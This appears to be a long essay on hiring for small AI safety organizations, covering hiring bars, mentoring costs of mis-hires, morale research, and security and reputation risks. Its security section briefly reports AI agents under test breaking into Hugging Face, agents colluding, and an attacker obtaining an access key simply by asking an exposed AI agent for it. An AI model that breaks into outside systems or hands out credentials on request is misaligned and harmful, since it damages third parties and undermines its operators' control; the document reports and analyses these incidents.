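The findings give a small safety organization reason to be wary when someone rejects the best performer on a work test because of a feeling in the last interview, though they don't show that it should hire strictly by score. The organization could at least record each such decision and the reason for it. Over the years, it would learn how the people it hired against the scores turned out.

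### Where the field's own tests go wrong

Several of the more valid methods in the first table of research results take their content from the job, while general tests of ability or personality tend to do less well. Hough and Oswald, in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, note that this contradicts the accepted view from the 1998 review. In principle this favors small organizations, since anyone can give a candidate a piece of real work, but in practice employers often test only something close to the skill they need.

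A test of the wrong skill can lead an organization to hire an unsuitable candidate and reject a suitable one in the same round. A recruiter in effective altruism has described an applicant for a research engineering job who was tested on general software engineering, though the job was probably mostly a particular kind of machine learning work. The recruiter also gives a hypothetical example of a manager who tests candidates for an executive assistant job on elegant writing. The manager hires a fine writer who works slowly and loses track of competing priorities, and rejects an experienced organizer whose emails are a little clumsy.

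Employers can also test for the right skill but demand too much of it. If a job needs only adequate strategic writing, a manager who keeps only the best writers may reject the person who would have been best at the rest of the job. The recruiter agrees that a bad hire is generally worse than missing a good one, but suspects that tests like these cause many organizations in the movement to miss a harmful number of good people. Matching the tests to the job would help even if employers stayed just as cautious.

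The 2026 interviews with candidates and employers contain similar cases. One organization used a work test built around one skill for a role whose description centered on another. Someone who matches candidates with employers had to screen people for "taste, judgment, and unique online presence" without a shared definition of those terms. Two assessors with different ideas of taste will disagree about the same person, and if assessors can't agree on scores, the scores are unlikely to predict job performance well.

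Assessors may also be new to the work they are assessing. This happens when an organization that began with research starts to hire for operations, communications or program management. In eight of the accounts, experienced candidates met interviewers who were still learning to judge people in those fields. Some interviewers relied heavily on questions written by AI, and some were early in their careers. Three organizations said they had difficulty interpreting credentials from outside the field. A commenter who had worked in financial services argued that this lack of confidence makes organizations cautious, since people who don't know what good work looks like in a role will put off decisions and favor candidates they already know.

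AI has also made the first stage of hiring less reliable. The interviewers heard about sloppy, machine-written applications, as they had expected, but also about CVs that matched the job description too precisely to be authentic. If easier applications brought another 500 unsuited people into the earlier example, the strict cut-off would let through ten suited people and about eight unsuited ones. The chance of a good hire would drop from 71% to about 55%, below the bar of 2/3. This assumes the test works as well as before, but AI may also help weak applicants look more like strong ones.

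Even an honest CV may be a poor guide to a candidate's suitability. The organization that saw impressive operations candidates struggle in work trials didn't say how many did, and a handful of trials would prove little. But its account fits the research, in which years of experience have a validity of only .07.

Zurek concludes in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that the field may lose many of its most promising applicants for fairly random reasons, since even the best selection methods correlate only moderately with performance. She adds that fellowships that look alike from outside, such as MATS and Astra, can have different admission criteria. A rejection from one is therefore weak evidence about how an applicant would do at the other, and a few rejections in a row may not be much evidence about whether someone could do useful work in the field.

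### Rejecting people because nobody can tell

A 2019 essay about grants in effective altruism gave two possible explanations for why new projects struggled to get money even though the movement had billions of dollars and many people looking for work. Funders might have high standards that they thought most new projects didn't meet. Or they might be "vetting-constrained", meaning that they had too few people to find out which projects were good, and so held back or funded established organizations instead. The essay concluded that both were probably true, but placed more emphasis on the shortage of vetting.

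Its evidence was anecdotal. One funder interviewed a start-up and rejected it, then said that it relied more on references because it lacked the expertise to evaluate such projects. Another start-up approached at least four funders. Three deferred to the fourth, which postponed its decision from November to December and then until after the holidays. At one point, that funder said it didn't have the capacity to review the application properly.

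The manager of one fund disagreed, at least about projects that aimed to build the movement itself. That fund had received fewer applications than it expected and had time to spare for vetting. It accepted roughly a quarter of the applications, and about half were clearly below its standard. The rest were borderline, and when the manager looked further into them, the first impression usually held. A year later the manager reported the same situation, and thought the real shortages were of mentoring and of efforts to seek out good projects.

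Much of the argument also applies to hiring. Suitable applicants may be rejected because nobody at a research group can assess their record, as with the engineer from a bank. If 5% of applicants are suitable and the reviewers learn nothing from her CV, their best estimate of the chance that she is suitable is 5%, however good she is. They reject her, as they would someone they know to be weak, because her estimated chance is below the bar. The two decisions look identical from outside, but they call for different remedies. Lowering the bar from 67% to 50% would not help an applicant whose chance the reviewers put at 5%, but a reviewer who understood banking software might raise that estimate to 70%.

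The parallel between hiring and funding projects has limits. A funder with money to spare can support every project it finds good enough, so each good project it fails to recognize is a loss. An employer with one post loses nothing by overlooking a suitable applicant if it hires another who is just as good. Employers also usually know more about the work than funders do, because the new hire will be joining it, although this is less true of a research group hiring its first head of communications. An employer can also give a candidate a trial task, which is harder to do with an organization that doesn't exist yet.

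Testing a finalist further before deciding can be worth a good deal. Suppose a finalist has a 50% chance of success, a good hire gains the employer 100 units, and a mis-hire loses it 200. An immediate offer has an expected value of −50, so leaving the post empty would be better. The employer could instead run a further test, such as a short work trial, that 80% of suited people pass and only 10% of unsuited people do. A finalist who passes has an 89% chance of being suited, and hiring only after a pass has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 − 0.05 × 200, or +30, before the cost of the test. If the test costs less than 30 units, an employer who rejects the finalist without running it gives up a gain it could have had without lowering its bar.

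## What does a mis-hire cost in mentoring time and team morale?

An extra test before an offer takes senior staff time, but hiring the wrong person usually takes far more. In a group of ten, the senior staff who interview candidates often also train the new hire, check their work and decide whether to keep them. They run short of mentoring capacity, which is the number of hours they can spend supervising others before the quality of supervision falls.

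### Where the hours go

A mis-hire first takes up senior staff's time during recruiting, when they have to mark the tests and interview the finalists. Training then takes up a mentor's time, because a junior researcher has to learn the group's methods, code and standards. In the first weeks, the mentor could often do the work faster alone.

Up to this point, a good hire and a mis-hire need about the same amount of mentoring. The mentor would normally step back now, but a weak hire still needs detailed instructions, and the mentor has to check the results and redo some of them. Eventually the mentor has to work out whether the problem is the person, the task or the supervision, and decide what to do. If the person has to leave, somebody must take over the unfinished work and the group must search again.

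In 2013, one of the leaders of GiveWell, an organization that researches charities for donors, wrote *We can’t (simply) buy capacity* in reply to people who asked why a group with money and too much work didn't simply hire. They reasoned that hiring would either increase the group's output or leave it unchanged. GiveWell found that hiring often lowered capacity in the short term, because senior staff had to stop their own work to train and evaluate the new person. When senior staff skipped this and relied on work they hadn't vetted, they ran into serious problems. Some hires and trial hires took more time than they gave back, while the ones who worked out gave back many times what they took.

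Ending a job that wasn't working out also took time. GiveWell felt it had made an implicit commitment to anyone who had quit a job or moved to join, so it tried to explain the problem, looked for a role that might fit better, and gave the person enough notice to find other work. Hiring could take 6 to 12 months or more from the start of a search to the new employee's first day, and the work changed so quickly that someone who suited the job at the interview might not suit it on arrival.

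GiveWell offered little evidence beyond its own experience, since it couldn't publish details about individual staff. It also limited the claim, saying that bookkeepers and web developers were much easier to hire because their tasks were well defined and a résumé showed whether a person had done them before. Neither was true of research. The distinction also applies well to a safety organization, where a mis-hired bookkeeper may cause other problems but shouldn't need a researcher's help every day.

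### An example in senior hours

Suppose a research group with two mentors hires a junior researcher. Each mentor can supervise for eight hours a week, 48 weeks a year. All figures here are illustrative.

A good hire needs five hours of training a week for the first 12 weeks and two hours of supervision a week after that. From the fourth month, the hire does work that would have taken the mentors eight hours a week. A weak hire needs eight hours a week at first and six later, makes more mistakes that a mentor has to fix, and from the fourth month saves the mentors only two hours a week.

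| Senior hours | Good hire, first year | Weak hire, dismissed at three months | Weak hire, dismissed after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Initial training | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Further supervision | 72 | 36 | 252 |
| Redoing work | 12 | 30 | 138 |
| Deciding to dismiss, and handing over | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| New search | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| **Total spent** | **224** | **306** | **650** |
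| Saved by the hire's work | 288 | 0 | 72 |
| **Net result** | **+64** | **−306** | **−578** |

In the first year, even the good hire saves the mentors only slightly more time than they spend recruiting, training and supervising that person. In the second year, when the mentors no longer need to recruit or train, the same person saves them 288 hours after subtracting supervision time.

The totals overstate what the group risks by making an offer. By then it has already spent 80 hours on recruiting, and if it turns the finalist down but still wants to fill the post, it will have to search again. Excluding both searches, the group gains 144 hours in the first year from a good hire. It loses 146 hours on a weak hire dismissed at three months and 418 on one dismissed after a year. Putting these numbers into the formula for the hiring bar gives the chance of success a finalist would need.

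| | Weak hire leaves at three months | Weak hire leaves after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Counting only the first year of a good hire | 50% | 74% |
| Counting two years of a good hire | 25% | 49% |

With these figures, slow dismissal is the strongest reason for caution. A group that plans for two years and always dismisses weak hires at three months should accept a finalist with a one-in-three chance of success, but it should turn the same person down if it lets weak hires stay for a year. The table leaves out salary and the loss of a better candidate who might have filled the post instead.

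Three months may not be long enough to tell, however. Open Philanthropy needed about two months to judge its trial research analysts, but the people MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 found that three-month fellowship projects were often too short to distinguish independent researchers from those who did well only under close supervision. The two juniors in the example differ in this way, and a mentor who supervises closely for the first three months may unintentionally hide the difference.

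Managers also delay firing people they already know they should let go. Commenting on Gretta Duleba's advice on LessWrong, a forum popular with people in AI safety, a start-up founder called their first hire "a terrible mistake". The founder kept her on for fear that firing someone so early would hurt morale, but later thought that keeping her was the worse error.

### Why the same hour costs some groups more

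Once training is over, the weak hire in the example takes nine hours of the mentors' time a week, six for supervision and three for repairs. An established good hire takes two. If the group has three established juniors, it can just fit the weak hire into its 16 hours, but it has no room to train anyone else. If it has five, the mentors are three hours over their limit every week and must either neglect the other juniors or give up some of their own research.

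A group with spare mentoring time loses little when a hire needs extra help, while a group with none to spare loses whatever the mentor would otherwise have done. *How to Hire a Team* (Duleba, 2026) assumes something close to the second situation. Duleba writes that "the actual costs of a person are almost entirely in management overhead", and tells managers to assume that each new employee will make the team worse off at first, and possibly forever.

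Duleba adds that management work grows roughly in proportion to team size, though some people need much more managing than others, and that coordination work grows faster. A team of three has three pairs of colleagues who may need to keep each other informed, and a team of ten has 45. She expects a team of six to absorb one or two new people without much trouble, but thinks adding seven to a team of three could make it unrecognizable.

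Duleba first advises managers not to hire a team if contractors or a simpler plan would do. If they must hire, she recommends being "relentlessly picky" and actively looking for reasons why each candidate isn't a fit. She says she wrote the list in under an hour, and she gives no data to support it. A commenter who has hired researchers disagreed with some of the core advice for that kind of hiring but didn't explain why. Duleba also plans for hires that go wrong. She expects every manager to regret some hires, and tells them to agree with each new person from the start how they will know if the job isn't working out.

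### Too few people to supervise

The best evidence that mentoring capacity is scarce in AI safety itself comes from MATS Research's interviews with 23 people, mostly founders and leaders of teams or programs. They described many able junior researchers trying to enter the field and too few senior ones to develop them. An organization can therefore have money for another salary but nobody to supervise the new hire, which is why technical organizations look for people who can set their own research direction and contribute almost immediately.

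This changes who counts as suitable, which goes further than raising the hiring bar. The good junior in the example would make up for the mentors' time by the end of the first year, but a group whose mentors have no hours left can't provide the initial 60 hours of training. It will reject both the good junior and the weak one, even if it can tell them apart perfectly. When candidates think a group is afraid of making a bad hire, it may therefore sometimes lack the time to train a good one.

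Some of the larger, well-established organizations in the interviews could have supervised more people, but internal limits on staff numbers kept them from hiring. Small organizations seldom have such bureaucratic limits, but they have fewer senior people to share the extra work when a hire goes badly.

MATS Research also argues that AI tools are raising the standard that junior staff must meet. According to the interviews, senior engineers get much more out of these tools because they notice and correct badly designed code from a model. Junior engineers can now ask a model for help instead of a colleague, but they often accept its code as it is and build on it until someone has to rewrite the whole thing. Organizations expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years, and more people with the judgment to choose projects and check what AI systems produce.

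If that is right, AI tools make a weak hire take up more of a mentor's time, because a junior who once wrote a hundred lines of poor code in a day can now produce a thousand, and the mentor has to read them. But the mentor can also use AI to check the work, and the interviews don't measure how much supervision juniors need with and without the tools. Some of the examples come from frontier AI companies, where engineers share very large codebases and a careless change can do more damage than in a small group's experiment.

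The interviews provide no counts, and MATS Research chose the organizations from its own knowledge of the field. It also has an interest in concluding that employers need programs like its own. When a reader asked how well the predictions in its 2024 report had held up, MATS Research replied that it hadn't formally checked.

None of these accounts gives the number of mis-hires. MATS Research doesn't report how many of its interviewees had made one, and GiveWell mentions only "cases". 80,000 Hours wrote in 2018 that a substantial fraction of hires, even in well-run projects, leave before they have contributed more than it took to find and manage them, but didn't give a figure. Without these numbers, nobody can tell whether organizations choose experienced people because juniors have failed them or because they expect juniors to fail.

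### Redwood Research's early growth

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that began technical AI safety work in 2021, is one of the few organizations in the field whose staffing problems people have debated publicly. In 2023, critics who had talked to current and former staff published an assessment saying that Redwood had grown quickly to a peak of 15 researchers, or about 20 counting interns and people on work trials, and had then shrunk to ten. They wrote that around ten people had been laid off or had left for other reasons.

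The critics blamed much of this on a lack of senior researchers with machine learning experience. They argued that Redwood had changed its research direction several times, and that each change led it to let several people go. Redwood had also brought in 30 to 50 junior people for a temporary research program, and the critics had heard that many of the projects failed because they had too little mentoring. They described burnout, dismissals with little warning, and work trials of up to four months that left people anxious about whether they would be hired. Redwood told the critics privately that it disagreed with their claim that its leaders didn't prioritize work culture.

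Redwood's chief executive, Nate Thomas, disputed other parts of the assessment, including the charge that Redwood had misunderstood earlier research. But he agreed that trying to expand too quickly had been a mistake, probably the organization's most important one. He said it had put stress on inexperienced managers and given some employees an unexpectedly bad time. Two people outside the management team had warned him more than once. He had worried that waiting for a clearer plan would slow Redwood's learning and deny people a chance to contribute, but he now thought he had been wrong. With fewer staff, he expected each person to get better management.

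Neither the critics nor Thomas described the people who left as mis-hires. People dismissed when a group drops their line of research may have been excellent at the job it hired them to do. Both sides agree that Redwood took on more people than its managers could look after, which supports the argument about mentoring capacity. When that happens, some suitable people will do badly, and an outsider counting departures would mistake them for mis-hires. Slower hiring would have helped them, though a higher hiring bar might not have helped much.

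A founder who has too little time to supervise a junior researcher may see the researcher struggle and decide to be pickier next time. If the cause was a lack of supervision, the next hire will struggle too, unless that person needs almost none.

### Putting a price on the time

People often quote 30% of first-year pay as the cost of a bad hire. The origin of that figure is untraced, so it is weak evidence. It also fits a small research group poorly, because it depends on the new hire's salary, while much of the loss is a more senior person's time.

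80,000 Hours has used $100,000 as an illustrative value for a month of senior staff time, or about $625 an hour. At that rate, 30% of a $100,000 salary would pay for 48 hours, a third of the time the weak hire in the example takes from mentors in three months. The full cost, including the hire's own pay, is as follows.

| | Dismissed at three months | Dismissed after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hours lost, at $625 each | $91,000 | $261,000 |
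| Salary | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $116,000 | $361,000 |

In the 2024 survey of leaders in effective altruism, the average value of filling a junior post was $272,000. If a good hire gains that much, the cost of a weak hire who leaves after three months justifies a hiring bar of 30%, and the cost of one who stays a year justifies a bar of 57%. Mentoring time raises the total cost well above the 30% rule's estimate, but even after a year the total is less than the figure of about $540,000 that would justify a bar of two in three. The remaining cost would have to come from harm to colleagues, or from the leaks and public damage that organizations also fear.

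### Can one person undo the work of several?

In 2018, 80,000 Hours warned that one disgruntled hire can temporarily undo the work of several good ones. If "several" means three, then in a group of ten, each of the other nine people would have to lose a third of their output. Whether such a large effect is plausible depends a good deal on what the bad hire does.

The standard academic source is the review *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006). It defines a bad apple as a group member who persistently withholds effort, expresses negative moods, or breaks norms of respect, for example by mocking or publicly embarrassing people. When someone shirks, colleagues feel taken advantage of and may do less themselves. Negative moods can spread to colleagues. Rudeness damages trust, and people who don't trust a colleague spend time watching that colleague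 instead of working.

Some of the studies in the review suggest that a team's worst member matters more than its average one. In 51 work teams, mostly in manufacturing, the agreeableness score of the least agreeable member predicted conflict and communication better than the team's average did. That member's score had a correlation of .32 with the team's performance, so it accounted for about a tenth of the differences in performance between teams. In another study, groups of socially calm people came up with 85.5 ideas on average, and groups of socially anxious people came up with 45.8. Groups with two of each came up with 53.2, well below the midpoint of about 66.

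Felps and colleagues call this evidence inadequate on its own. Most of the findings came from studies designed for other purposes, and they measured personality, although an irritable person can behave well at work. The evidence on mood is also mixed. In one experiment, a participant trained to act cheerful or gloomy influenced the rest of the group, but gloom spread no more than cheerfulness. *Rotten to the core* (2007), a University of Washington press release about the review, makes the stronger claim that a bad apple can spoil a team but one or two good workers can't restore it.

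The review leaves out people who are willing but lack the ability to do the job, because colleagues tend to sympathize with them and make up for their shortcomings. The harm they do should be in proportion to their own poor work, without the wider damage that a bad apple can cause. This omission matters a great deal for small safety organizations because the mis-hire at the center of the MATS interviews, a junior researcher who needs too much supervision, is usually this kind of person. Colleagues' help takes time, but the example already counts that time as supervision and repairs.

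The other limit is that, according to Felps and colleagues, a bad apple is likely to do only modest harm if teammates can persuade the person to change, or can remove or isolate them. The severe effects come when teammates can do none of these, which can happen because the person is in charge, leaders won't act, or the group depends on knowledge that only that person has. People then protect themselves by losing their temper, taking quiet revenge or withdrawing from the team.

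A small organization can often act faster than a large one, since everyone sees the problem and the founder can dismiss people directly. Felps and colleagues note that small groups tend to tolerate less bad behavior. But a ten-person research group may have only one engineer who understands its code, and it may tolerate a lot from that engineer because it can't easily replace them. The review therefore gives more reason for care in hiring a research director or a sole engineer than in hiring one of several junior researchers.

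Coding Horror's *The Bad Apple*, a post on a programming blog, describes an experiment by Felps in which groups with a bad apple did 30 to 40% worse than others. This much-quoted figure would support the 2018 claim almost exactly. The members argued more, shared less information and began to copy the bad apple's behavior. In a group of ten, a fall of that size would be equivalent to losing the work of three or four people. The account is second-hand, though, and it would be unwise to use a result from temporary groups to estimate what happens over a year in an organization that can dismiss people.

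Better data exist for a very different kind of workplace. *Toxic Workers* (Housman and Minor, 2015) studied 58,542 hourly employees in frontline service jobs, such as customer support, at 11 firms. It classed workers as toxic if their employer had fired them for harmful conduct, which happened to about 5%. This definition captures the more extreme cases because it leaves out anyone who wasn't caught and fired.

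Toxic workers were more productive than average, so an employer who looked only at output would have rated them highly. They were also more likely to be overconfident, to show little concern for others and to have claimed in the job test that people should always follow the rules. Housman and Minor suggest that some applicants give the answer they think will get them hired. The firms assigned new workers to teams almost at random, which helped the researchers separate the effect of a person's colleagues from the effect of the person's own character.

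According to the Harvard Gazette (2015), Housman and Minor estimated that avoiding a toxic worker saved $12,489, excluding legal costs, while replacing an average worker with one from the top 1% gained $5,303. They describe the ratio as nearly two to one, though the ratio of the dollar amounts is slightly higher.

Whether this supports fearing a bad hire more than missing a good one depends on the job. A customer support worker can only handle so many calls, so even the best adds only a few thousand dollars' worth of work. An outstanding researcher could be worth far more than a toxic one costs. The study also measures misconduct, so it can't show what an employer loses by hiring somebody pleasant who isn't good enough. If the 5% rate applied to a group that hires one person a year, the group would make a toxic hire about once in 20 years.

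Smaller effects on morale could still matter. If a mis-hire in a group of ten lowered the output of the other nine by 10%, and each of them did work worth $200,000 a year, the group would lose $180,000 over a year. That would raise the cost of the weak hire in the earlier example to about $540,000 and justify a hiring bar of about 67%. If only one mis-hire in five had this effect, the expected cost would be about $397,000 and the bar 59%. If every mis-hire had it but the group dismissed each one at three months, the cost would be about $161,000 and the bar 37%.

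## What harm can a mis-hire do to security and reputation?

The argument that an employer can try a risky hire and undo the mistake later is weakest for harm to security and reputation. An organization that dismisses a weak researcher stops losing a mentor's time, but firing someone who leaked a confidential document does not undo the leak, and the AI company that supplied the document may never share another.

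### What there is to protect

Many small safety organizations hold little that an outsider would want to steal. A training program has applicants' personal details and referees' frank opinions, and a policy group may have information that an official shared in confidence. Organizations that test AI models hold much more sensitive material. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what advanced AI systems can do, sorts its data into four levels.

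| Level | What METR holds |
|---|---|
| Published | Test results and transcripts that anyone can read |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results from public models, and the keys (secret codes) that give access to those models |
| Sensitive model access | Outputs of unreleased models, reasoning that companies hide from users, and keys to unreleased models or to models without their usual safeguards |
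| Highly sensitive information | Companies' secrets, such as how they train a model, when they will release it, and what has gone wrong internally |

A criminal with an access key to a model that lacks safeguards could use the model to plan attacks. Leaking a company's release date does the public less harm, but the company might stop sharing its plans. Organizations also need to protect their evaluation tasks, because a model trained on a test's questions can score well without having the ability the test measures.

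Insiders are a particular risk because they have legitimate access and know how the organization works. They may be careless, disclose information deliberately, or have got the job under a false identity.

### Carelessness

In March 2026, a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. The researcher meant to keep strangers out with a Google login, but the app was "vibe-coded" (an AI tool had written much of it), and a flaw silently disabled the login. The server stayed open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and obtained an access key by asking one of the agents for it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run public models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits.

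METR lost little money because the models' developer had donated the credits. It was slow to notice the theft because its own tests use models heavily and the key had no spending limit. METR found no sign that the attacker got anything except the key, and it calls the episode a near miss. The researcher had no access to the two most sensitive levels of data. If the server had held a key to an unreleased model, the same mistake could have been far more serious.

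None of this shows that the researcher was a mis-hire. Someone can be excellent at research and still make a mistake on a home project, and few hiring processes would reveal that risk beforehand. METR responded by changing its systems and rules. It clarified what staff may put on personal devices, started reviewing apps before researchers make them public, added spending alerts, and hired a security lead.

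A second incident shows that access limits can fail too. In May 2026, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, probed METR's public systems and tried to trick its staff into giving up passwords. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a database through its public website. The database wasn't meant to hold sensitive data, but some sensitive model data had ended up in it by mistake. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw, and METR believes the attackers never found it.

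RAND, an American research organization, also treats carelessness as a security risk in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It asked security experts how attackers might steal a model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND noted that much of that risk comes from people who mean no harm.

Few small safety organizations hold the weights of an advanced model, so RAND's newer work applies to them more directly. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., July 2026) extends the analysis to the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. A person can give away such an idea in a short conversation. Experts at the study's workshop ranked human threats highest, including employees who accidentally reveal something over a drink or in a conference talk. They also thought that even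 amateurs could exploit former employees.

Both RAND studies rely on expert judgment and don't estimate how often such leaks happen. Such slips are plausible in AI safety, where organizations often hire through personal connections and people at rival groups may be friends, but nobody appears to have counted them.

### Deliberate disclosure

An employee may pass on secrets for money, out of resentment or on principle. RAND points out that someone who wants an employee's help doesn't have to reveal who they are or what they want. They can invent a story to suit the employee's beliefs. For example, they might tell an employee who wants slower AI progress that a stolen file will help bring it about.

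Small safety organizations often look for that conviction in the people they hire. Commitment to the cause may make someone less likely to sell secrets but more likely to fall for such a story. RAND gives historical examples of spies who acted on their political beliefs, including an American intelligence analyst whom Cuba recruited. It doesn't describe a case at an AI safety organization, so for now the risk there is only plausible.

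Some deliberate disclosures do good. An evaluator who discovers that a company is hiding a serious danger may be right to tell a regulator, even if this breaks a promise of confidentiality. An organization that hires only people who would never disclose anything might have no one willing to report such a danger.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, decided to keep most of its results internal unless it explicitly chose to release them. Its head, Nate Soares (2018), explained the policy in *2018 Update*. MIRI was looking for a clearer theory of how to build AI that reliably does what people intend. Soares feared that such a theory might also help people build more powerful AI, and he thought nobody could tell years in advance which ideas would do so.

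He also had reasons unrelated to leaks. MIRI's researchers had been holding back from ideas that might be dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely in closed sessions where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. They could also spend less time explaining half-finished work to outsiders.

The policy required staff to be in Berkeley to work on the projects MIRI considered most exciting. It also required them to keep most of their results private, so someone who left after three years might have little to show the next employer.

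Soares also expected secrecy to make it harder for MIRI to attract and evaluate researchers, because it would have fewer chances to work with outsiders and notice who was good. A group that keeps secrets may therefore make more mis-hires and suffer more from each one. MIRI hoped to make up for some of the lost contact through internships, summer fellowships and four-and-a-half-day workshops, where its staff could meet possible recruits.

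Even so, MIRI was widening its search from a rare type of mathematician to very good programmers, and it didn't require a PhD or research experience. Soares also thought MIRI's ideas at the time were of little practical use to most AI researchers, so on his account a leak in 2018 would probably have done little immediate harm. The case for secrecy depended on what the ideas might lead to later, which neither MIRI nor its critics could check.

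### False identities

A spy can also apply for a job. RAND calls this "candidate placement" and gives the example of Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union. A government can train people years ahead without preparing them for a particular employer, because many organizations select for similar things. RAND considers this more expensive than recruiting an existing employee. A small group with access to unreleased models might be worth the expense, but there is no publicly known case of a planted employee at such a group.

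Fraud for wages is much better documented. In May 2022, the US State Department, the Treasury and the FBI jointly warned that North Korea had sent thousands of skilled IT workers abroad who posed as Americans or other foreigners to get remote jobs. Most wanted salaries, which help pay for the country's weapons programs, but some used their access to help hackers. In January 2025, the FBI added that some of these workers had copied their employers' code and data and then demanded a ransom.

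Ordinary hiring checks can miss impostors. KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, reported in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. The company became suspicious when the laptop it had sent the new hire started loading malware. It said it lost no data.

A higher hiring bar offers little protection against an impostor, who may be a capable programmer and do excellent work on the work test. Organizations are better protected if they check documents carefully, call former employers on phone numbers they found themselves, and meet the finalist in person before granting any access. These checks take a few hours, and almost every honest applicant will pass them. Small groups that hire remotely from an open pool of applicants have the most reason to do them.

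### When evaluators work inside AI companies

A bad hire can do more harm as AI companies let outsiders see more. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then allowed three outsiders to study the agents' behavior. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two were METR employees and the third was a Redwood Research employee working as a METR contractor. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning.

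The public saw less than the investigators did. OpenAI agreed to let METR describe the scope and terms of the work in general, but OpenAI could remove any other confidential information from the published report. It also limited METR to quoting thirty passages of raw reasoning. The investigators therefore left knowing things that OpenAI considered valuable and that they had to keep confidential.

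METR took no payment for the work, but it used about $400,000 of free credits and acknowledges that it depends on good relationships with AI companies. It says that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. If one of the three had leaked the transcripts, OpenAI might have shut METR out, and other companies might have refused to admit any outside evaluator. These outcomes are plausible, but no leak has shown whether they would happen.

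A LessWrong commenter on METR's post about the investigation blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and suggested that the law should force companies to allow investigations of serious incidents. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on a company's goodwill. It would probably also bring stricter vetting, because a government that forced a company to open its systems would want to know who was getting access.

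Demand for trusted evaluators is likely to grow. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. METR also wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious cases of AI misbehavior, or at least review the companies' own investigations. It has recorded dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. An organization can staff a six-day visit with three people it already knows well. To keep evaluators at several companies for months, it would need more people, and some of them might be recent hires.

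The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, has advertised jobs that require the government's baseline vetting check, which covers identity, the right to work, recent employment and unspent criminal convictions. Some posts require higher clearance, for which officials also look at a candidate's finances and usually expect several years of residence in the UK. A small charity can't get such clearance for its staff on its own, because a candidate needs a sponsor in government or at an approved contractor.

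Most small organizations probably don't need to go that far. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe five levels of security and reserve intensive vetting for the top two, which are meant to resist the intelligence services of capable states. Those levels also restrict travel, remote work and communication. At the third level, which is meant to stop criminal groups and disloyal employees, an organization classifies its information, separates it into compartments and runs a program to detect insider threats. An evaluator could also concentrate its checks on the few people who will handle a company's secrets, perhaps five on a staff of 30.

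### How one person's conduct affects an organization's reputation

Outsiders may know a small organization through only two or three of its staff. If one of six people at a policy group writes something foolish, an official who has met nobody else there may doubt the whole group. The doubt can extend to the group's funders, because critics may see a grant as an endorsement and a few funders support many of the field's organizations.

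Staff can try to separate their own views from their employer's. One of the Hugging Face investigators later wrote a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, and noted that its opinions didn't represent the author's employer or fellow investigators. Such notes help with careful readers, but they can't stop others from associating the views with the employer.

In April 2025, three people who had worked at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, announced a company called Mechanize. Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett planned to build simulated workplaces for training and testing AI agents, with the long-term aim of automating all work. TechCrunch reported that critics attacked this aim and what it seemed to imply about Epoch. Some suspected that Epoch's research, which donors concerned about AI risk had helped fund, had been useful to people building more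 powerful AI. In a joking post on X, an Epoch director called the situation a communications crisis.

Epoch's reputation for independence was already under strain. A few months earlier, it had been criticized because some mathematicians who wrote problems for its FrontierMath test had not known that OpenAI was paying for the test. More careful hiring of junior staff would not have prevented that dispute, because it concerned decisions by Epoch's leaders.

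Mechanize's founders saw their plan as beneficial. Besiroglu argued that automating work would create enormous wealth and raise living standards. He and Erdil had written about AI and explosive economic growth while at Epoch, so their interest in the subject was public. Epoch also presented itself as a research institute, and its staff didn't have to agree about how dangerous AI was.

The case is poor evidence about mis-hires. Leaving a nonprofit to start a company is not misconduct, and nothing suggests that Epoch regarded any of the three as unsuited to their jobs there. Besiroglu had helped to found Epoch, so no hiring process could have screened him out. A test of agreement with the goals of AI safety might have excluded the other two, but Epoch would then have lost their research as well. The case does show that people will judge a small organization by what its former staff do, though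 there are no public figures on whether Epoch lost money or partners as a result.

### How far these risks should raise the hiring bar

In the earlier example of a junior researcher, a good hire gained the organization $272,000 and a weak one who stayed a year lost it $361,000, so the hiring bar was 57%. The next table adds the risk that a mis-hire causes a serious breach. The $10 million loss is an invented figure for the harm to the organization and everyone else. The last column applies if the organization limits what new staff can access and this reduces the loss from a breach to $1 million.

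| Chance that a mis-hire causes a breach | Hiring bar if a breach costs $10 million | Hiring bar if a breach costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 58% | 57% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 58% |
| 1 in 20 | 76% | 60% |

If mis-hires very rarely cause breaches, even the risk of a large breach hardly changes how cautious an organization should be in hiring. If one mis-hire in 20 causes a breach, the organization should be much more cautious, unless it can limit access.

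Nobody knows which row is right. If one hire in 100 causes a breach, a group that makes 30 hires still has about a three-in-four chance of having no breach, so it can learn little from a clean record. Nobody can estimate the rate from a few well-known incidents either, because people hear about the breaches but not about the thousands of hires who caused none. Organizations also have reasons to keep quiet about breaches, and some never discover them.

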